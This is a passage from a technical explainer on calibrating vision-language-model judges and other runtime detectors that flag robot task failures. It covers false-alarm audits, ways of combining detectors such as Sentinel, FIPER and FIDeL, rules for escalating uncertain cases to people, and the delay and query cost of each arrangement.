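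Suppose a judge raises alarms in 100 of 1,000 episodes, and ten of those are too dangerous to continue. The program lets 45 of the other 90 run to the end, and 27 of them succeed. This suggests that about 54 of the 90 alarms were false. If 880 of the episodes without an alarm also succeeded, the estimated false-alarm rate is

54 / (54 + 880) = 5.8%

The outcomes of the ten dangerous episodes remain unknown. If all ten alarms were false, the estimate would be 64/944, or 6.8%. The sample adds uncertainty too, because with 27 successes in 45 episodes, the 95% confidence interval for the share of alarms that are false runs from 44% to 74%. Allowing for both, the false-alarm rate could be from about 4% to 8%. This audit would rule out a rise to 17% like the one on HoliSafe-Bench, but it can't show whether a 5% limit still holds.

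In the same audit, between 36 and 46 of the alarms were correct and the judge missed 20 failures, so its estimated detection rate was roughly 64–70%, before allowing for sampling error.

The program has to make the random choice, because a supervisor who lets the robot continue whenever an alarm looks false will overestimate the false-alarm rate. The safety check should come before the random choice, so that it doesn't depend on which episodes the program picks. If someone later has to stop an audited episode, its outcome is unknown, and the operator should include it in the uncertainty, as with the ten dangerous episodes.

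The audit wastes time when an alarm is correct. In the example, 18 of the 45 audited episodes failed after the judge had flagged them. The other 27 succeeded, and the robot would have abandoned them without the audit. An audit therefore wastes the least time when most alarms are false, which is also when the operator most needs to know about them.

The results can also partly correct the bias in recalibration. If the program lets half of the eligible alarmed episodes continue, each audited success should count twice in the new calibration set, to also represent a success that the judge interrupted. An adaptive threshold should rise by twice the usual amount after each audited false alarm. Both corrections still miss the successes among episodes too dangerous to continue.

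To check one task or time of day separately, the operator needs enough audited alarms from it. If one alarm in twenty comes from the night shift, a random sample of 45 alarms will include only two or three from that shift. The operator could let the agent continue after a larger share of night alarms, as long as each of those alarms counts for less in the overall estimate.

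## How should the judge be combined with other detectors and with people?

An operator can run a VLM judge alongside another detector and stop the robot if either raises an alarm, or only if both do. Alternatively, a detector that needs little compute can run continuously and call the VLM only when something looks wrong. The choice greatly affects false alarms, even with the same two detectors.

### Stopping when either detector raises an alarm

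Sentinel stops the robot if either its VLM or STAC raises an alarm. The VLM checks whether the robot is making progress, and STAC checks whether the policy's plans keep changing. In Agia and colleagues' tasks with robot arms, the policy plans 16 actions, the robot carries out the first four, and then the policy makes a new plan. The last 12 actions of the old plan cover the same moments as the first 12 of the new one, so STAC can compare them.

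Comparing single plans would be misleading because these policies choose among plans at random. If the robot can pass an obstacle on either side, two successive plans may go opposite ways although nothing is wrong. STAC therefore samples at least 32 plans each time and compares the two groups. One of its measures is the maximum mean discrepancy:

distance = average similarity within the old group + average similarity within the new group − 2 × average similarity between the groups

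The similarity of two plans is 1 if they are identical and approaches 0 as they move apart. The distance between the old and new groups of plans is close to zero if both contain the same mix of left and right, and it grows when the new plans go somewhere the old ones did not.

A policy can also carry out a bad plan consistently. On the blanket task, for example, STAC detected only 12% of failures. The VLM is used to detect such cases.

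The table shows false-alarm and detection rates for three tasks. The VLM is GPT-4o for the box and the chair, and the three-prompt Claude ensemble for the blanket. The last row is calculated from the others, since the share of episodes that both detectors flag equals the sum of their separate shares minus the share that at least one flags.

| Alarm rule | Box: false alarms | Box: detection | Blanket: false alarms | Blanket: detection | Chair: false alarms | Chair: detection |
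|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STAC alone | 6% | 99% | 7% | 12% | 10% | 80% |
| VLM alone | 9% | 77% | 7% | 85% | 0% | 90% |
| Either (Sentinel) | 13% | 100% | 11% | 88% | 10% | 100% |
| Both | about 2% | 76% | 2–3% | 9% | 0% | 70% |

The combination works best when each detector catches what the other misses. On the chair task, STAC missed two of the ten failures and GPT-4o missed one, but together they caught all ten. In a set of simulated box and blanket episodes where most failures involved consistent but wrong actions, STAC alone detected 44% of failures, while Sentinel detected 93% with a false-alarm rate 7 percentage points higher.

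In the box episodes in the table, the VLM added little to STAC. At these rates, if 90 of 1,000 episodes failed, adding GPT-4o would detect about one more failure and cause about 64 more false alarms. Accuracy fell from 96% with STAC alone to 91% with both. On the blanket task, it fell from 90% with the ensemble alone to 88% with both. An operator who knew how the robot would fail could therefore have done better with one detector. Operators usually don't know this in advance, which is the argument for running both.

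An "either" rule also keeps every false alarm the VLM raises. On the blanket task, Agia and colleagues reduced Sentinel's false-alarm rate from 20% to 11% by using a prompt ensemble instead of only the basic prompt, while detection rose from 82% to 88%.

### Sharing one false-alarm limit

If two detectors have false-alarm rates δ₁ and δ₂, an "either" rule has the rate

δ₁ + δ₂ − share of successes that both flag

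If either detector can raise an alarm, the combined false-alarm rate is at least the larger of their individual rates, δ₁ and δ₂, and at most their sum. To keep the combined rate within 5%, an operator could limit each detector to 2.5%. Conformal calibration would then need at least 39 successful episodes.

The operator can avoid splitting the limit by calibrating the combined score once. The first step is to put the two scores on a common scale, for instance by dividing each by its typical peak in a separate set of successful episodes. The combined score is the larger of the two scaled scores, and its highest value in each episode goes into the conformal formula.

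Suppose STAC's total typically reaches 4 and the VLM's score typically peaks at 0.2. An episode with peaks of 6 and 0.5 has ratios of 1.5 and 2.5, so its combined score is the larger ratio, 2.5. With 39 calibration episodes and a 5% limit, the threshold is the 38th smallest combined score. If that score is 3.0, the system raises an alarm when STAC's total exceeds 12 or the VLM's score exceeds 0.6.

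The gain from this depends on how often the detectors wrongly flag the same episodes. If their false alarms are independent, two limits of 2.5% allow a combined rate of up to 4.9%. The main benefit of a single calibration is then that it needs less data, since 19 successes are enough for one 5% limit. If the detectors always flag the same successes, separate limits allow only 2.5% in total, and a single calibration could lower both thresholds and detect more failures.

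A VLM that returns only a verdict can't share a false-alarm limit in this way. The Claude ensemble alone flagged 7% of successes on the blanket task, so no threshold for STAC could bring Sentinel's false-alarm rate below 7%. Agia and colleagues acknowledge that accepting an alarm from either detector may increase false alarms.

### Requiring both detectors to agree

If both detectors must flag a failure before an alarm is raised, neither the false-alarm rate nor the detection rate can exceed the lower of the two detectors' rates. This rule is useful only if both detectors respond to the same failures. On the box task, requiring STAC to agree would have cut GPT-4o's false-alarm rate from 9% to about 2% with almost no loss of detection, because STAC flagged nearly every failure. On the blanket task, the same rule would have detected only 9% of failures.

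*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, by Römer, Kobras and colleagues, describes FIPER, a system that measures how unfamiliar a robot's observations are and how uncertain its policy is about what to do next. These two signals usually appear together before the robot fails, and neither comes from a VLM.

To measure unfamiliarity, the researchers train a small network on successful episodes to reproduce the outputs of another network with fixed random weights. It learns to match them on familiar observations, and the mismatch tends to grow on new ones. To measure uncertainty, FIPER samples many plans from the policy, sorts the predicted positions of the robot's hand into bins and computes the entropy

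−Σ p log₂ p

where p is the share of samples in each bin. If half the plans go left and half go right, filling two bins, the entropy is 1 bit. If they scatter evenly over 16 bins, it is 4 bits. Entropy therefore stays low when the policy has two clear options, even if these are far apart.

FIPER sums each signal over a short window of recent steps and raises an alarm when both sums exceed their thresholds. This bounds the false-alarm rate whatever the other signal is, because the alarm can sound only when the uncertainty signal is above its threshold, and calibration limits how often that happens in successful episodes. An operator could therefore require both a calibrated detector's alarm and a VLM's bare verdict of failure without losing the detector's bound.

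Römer and colleagues tested FIPER on three simulated and two real tasks and averaged the results over false-alarm limits from 1% to 10%. They compared three types of threshold. The proof covers two of them, a constant threshold and a moving band calibrated on whole episodes, but not the third, a simpler moving threshold that treats each moment separately.

| Alarm rule | Threshold | False-alarm rate | Detection rate |
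|---|---|---|---|
| Both signals | Constant | 13% | 59% |
| Both signals | Moving band | 16% | 72% |
| Both signals | Simple moving threshold | 35% | 92% |
| Either signal | Constant | 57% | 93% |
| Either signal | Moving band | 82% | 98% |
| Either signal | Simple moving threshold | 95% | 100% |

Requiring agreement greatly reduced false alarms with every type of threshold. But Römer and colleagues chose the version they present as their best by a measure that rewards early detection. It detects 92% of failures and would interrupt 35% of successful episodes. If 9% of episodes failed, about 21% of its alarms would be correct, compared with 31% for the moving band.

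Even the versions that the proof covers raised false alarms two to three times as often as the average limit of 5.5%. This doesn't contradict the proof, because many of the test episodes, including all those on real robots, took place in changed conditions. Each real task also had only ten successes, too few for most of these limits.

Waiting for both signals to agree delays the alarm. FIPER's alarms came on average 30% of the way to the time limit, compared with 18% for the unfamiliarity signal alone and 25% for the uncertainty signal alone.

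If each detector has a 5% false-alarm limit and the two rarely raise false alarms together, their combined rate is far below 5%. An operator could therefore lower both thresholds, which may recover some of the lost detection. The operator could calibrate once on the smaller of the two scaled scores, using its highest value in each episode. Römer and colleagues found no improvement from a weighted combination of their scores, but a weighted sum lets one very high score make up for a low one, so their result doesn't test a rule that requires both scores to be high.

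### Using the VLM to dismiss false alarms

In a cascade, a cheap detector runs all the time, and the VLM examines only the cases it flags. The VLM can then remove false alarms but can't add any. Suppose the cheap detector has false-alarm rate F₁ and detection rate D₁, and the VLM confirms a share f of its false alarms and a share d of its correct ones. Then

false-alarm rate = F₁ × f

detection rate = D₁ × d

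For example, a sensitive detector might flag 20% of successes and 95% of failures. If the VLM confirms 20% of the false alarms and 90% of the correct ones, the cascade flags 4% of successes and 85.5% of failures. When 2% of episodes fail, the share of alarms that are correct rises from about 9% to 30%, and the VLM examines only 21.5% of episodes.

The operator has to measure f and d on cases that the first detector flagged. These are likely to be harder than average, so the VLM's overall error rates could be misleading. Raising the first detector's threshold would also reduce false alarms, so the VLM is worth adding only if it misses fewer failures for the same reduction.

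Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret, in *Failure Identification in Imitation Learning via Statistical and Semantic Filtering*, built a cascade called FIDeL to separate harmless surprises from failures. A person walking past in the background is unusual but no reason to stop, while a spilled cup is a failure. FIDeL works in three steps:

1. **Compare.** A vision model divides each camera image into patches and converts them to numbers. FIDeL finds the moment in past demonstrations that best matches the current image overall, and scores how much the patches differ from it.
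2. **Flag.** A conformal threshold for each patch and moment determines which differences are unusual. FIDeL flags the image if the share of unusual patches exceeds a percentage that the operator chooses.
3. **Filter.** Qwen 2.5, a model with 7 billion parameters, receives a description of the task, the matching image from a demonstration, the current image and a heatmap of the differences. It identifies what has changed and decides whether the change is harmless or a failure.

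The researchers tested FIDeL on recordings of a person remotely controlling the robot in ten household and industrial tasks, and on a soldering task performed by a learned policy. On the soldering task, the true negative rate of the detector without the VLM fell by 23% when harmless anomalies were counted as normal. With the VLM filter, FIDeL detected 85.8% of anomalies that were not harmless and had a true negative rate of 74.8%, apparently on the same task.

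That is still a false-alarm rate of 25%, and it applies to single images, so the rate per episode could be much higher.

The filter also dismissed some real failures. Rolland and colleagues show one soldering episode in which the VLM removed many false alarms but introduced "a small number of false negatives". They don't count these across the tests or give the detection rate without the filter, so we don't know how many real failures it dismissed overall.

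An operator could limit how often the VLM wrongly dismisses real failures by calibrating its score on recorded failures that the lightweight detector flagged. Keeping such dismissals to 5% takes at least 19 of these recorded failures. If the lightweight detector also misses at most 5% of failures, the two together miss at most 10%, as long as conditions stay the same.

### Which cases should go to a person?

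A judge can also abstain on an uncertain case and pass it to a person or a slower, more capable model. Referring every case in which calibration rules out neither label can create a lot of work. In the driving study, that would have been more than a third of the frames that Qwen judged.

Disagreement between prompts seems a natural sign of uncertainty, but Weng and colleagues found that it was usually not the best one. They used the average score over 15 prompts as the judge's answer and compared three ways to rank cases by uncertainty:

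- the standard deviation of the 15 scores, which measures disagreement;
- the entropy of the average score, which is highest when the average is 0.5;
- the margin of one chosen prompt, meaning how close its score is to 0.5.

For each ranking, the study removed the most uncertain cases and averaged the error rate among the rest, over shares of retained cases from 50% to 100%. Entropy gave the lowest error rate in 11 of the 14 combinations of model and benchmark, disagreement in two and margin in one. When the judge had to keep at least 90% of cases, entropy was best in nine combinations and disagreement in five. Margin was usually best for minimising calibration error among the retained cases.

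A likely reason is that disagreement misses cases where every prompt is equally unsure. If all 15 scores are 0.5, their standard deviation is zero, even though the answer is no better than a coin toss. The average score shows this uncertainty, and it also tends towards 0.5 when confident prompts contradict each other.

Ranking by entropy means referring the cases whose average is closest to 0.5. An operator whose alarm threshold is 0.8 should probably refer cases near 0.8 instead, because a small error in those scores would change the decision. Weng and colleagues did not test this.

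#### Escalating with a guarantee

The operator also has to decide how uncertain the judge must be before it passes a case on. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) presents a method for language models that compare written answers. A cheap model judges first and passes a case to a stronger one when its confidence is below a threshold. The method uses labelled cases to set the threshold so that, with a stated level of confidence, the judgements the system keeps agree with people's at a chosen rate.

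The threshold comes from a series of tests. Suppose an operator wants at most 5% errors among the cases the judge decides itself, with 95% confidence. The operator starts with the strictest threshold and loosens it step by step:

| Threshold | Labelled cases the judge keeps | Errors | Chance of so few errors if the true rate were 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 100 | 1 | 3.7% |
| Medium | 150 | 2 | 1.8% |
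| Loose | 200 | 6 | 12% |

A threshold passes if that chance is at most 5%. The strict and medium thresholds pass and the loose one doesn't, so the operator uses the medium one. Because the order is fixed in advance and testing stops at the first failure, the chance of accepting a threshold with an error rate above 5% is itself at most 5%.

Limiting a runtime judge's overall error rate would not be enough, because a judge that never raises an alarm would pass the test if failures were rare. The operator could instead apply the test only to "failure" verdicts, which would guarantee that at least 95% of automatic stops are correct. Failures would then need to be as common in the labelled cases as they are when the robot is in use, because the share of correct stops depends on the failure rate.

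The guarantee doesn't limit how many cases the judge refers to a person. A poor judge can meet it by referring almost everything, and each referral of a successful episode takes someone's attention, just as a false alarm does.

### Delay and the cost of queries

A second opinion is useful only if it arrives in time. In a 2024 study by Agia and colleagues, GPT-4o's correct alarms on the box task were timed at about 21 seconds into the 24 allowed. But the detectors were run on recordings afterwards, so those times appear to mark the latest image in the query, not when the reply arrived. GPT-4o took 14 seconds on average to reply, so a typical warning would have arrived about 11 seconds after the episode ended.

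Smaller models can now respond much faster. In the 2026 tests described earlier, Qwen3-VL-8B took 2.3 seconds per check and the fine-tuned RoboMeter took about a tenth of a second. A short answer also takes less time than one that begins with a written analysis, as Sentinel's does.

While waiting for the VLM's reply, the robot must either pause or continue. If it pauses, every false alarm from the lightweight detector causes a short stop, even when the VLM later dismisses it. If it continues, a real failure has time to get worse. Sentinel lets the robot continue because STAC handles urgent failures. A cascade like FIDeL has no such backup if the VLM must confirm every alarm, so an operator might let the lightweight detector stop the robot immediately when its score is very high.

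Prompt ensembles add to the delay. At 14 seconds per reply, running three prompts one after another would take 42 seconds, and running 15 would take three and a half minutes. Sending them at once avoids most of that delay, but the system then has to wait for the slowest reply. If one reply in ten is slow and the delays are independent, at least one will be slow 27% of the time with three prompts and 79% with 15.

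A system that takes a majority vote of three prompts can run them one at a time and skip the third when the first two agree, because the third can't change the result. If the first two disagree on 20% of cases, this takes an average of 2.2 queries per case instead of three.

A cascade can save far more. With the rates in the earlier example, the cheap detector flags 215 of 1,000 episodes. If the VLM examines each flagged episode once, the number of queries is:

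| Arrangement | One prompt | Three prompts | 15 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLM examines every episode twice, as in Sentinel | 2,000 | 6,000 | 30,000 |
| VLM examines only flagged episodes, once | 215 | 645 | 3,225 |

Running three prompts in the cascade takes about a third as many queries as using one prompt to examine every episode twice. The saving shrinks if the cheap detector raises several alarms per episode, or if changed conditions make it flag almost everything, as happened to the image-similarity detectors with the rescaled boxes. Rolland and colleagues warn that too many false alarms from their detector would slow FIDeL down, because each one triggers a time-consuming VLM check.
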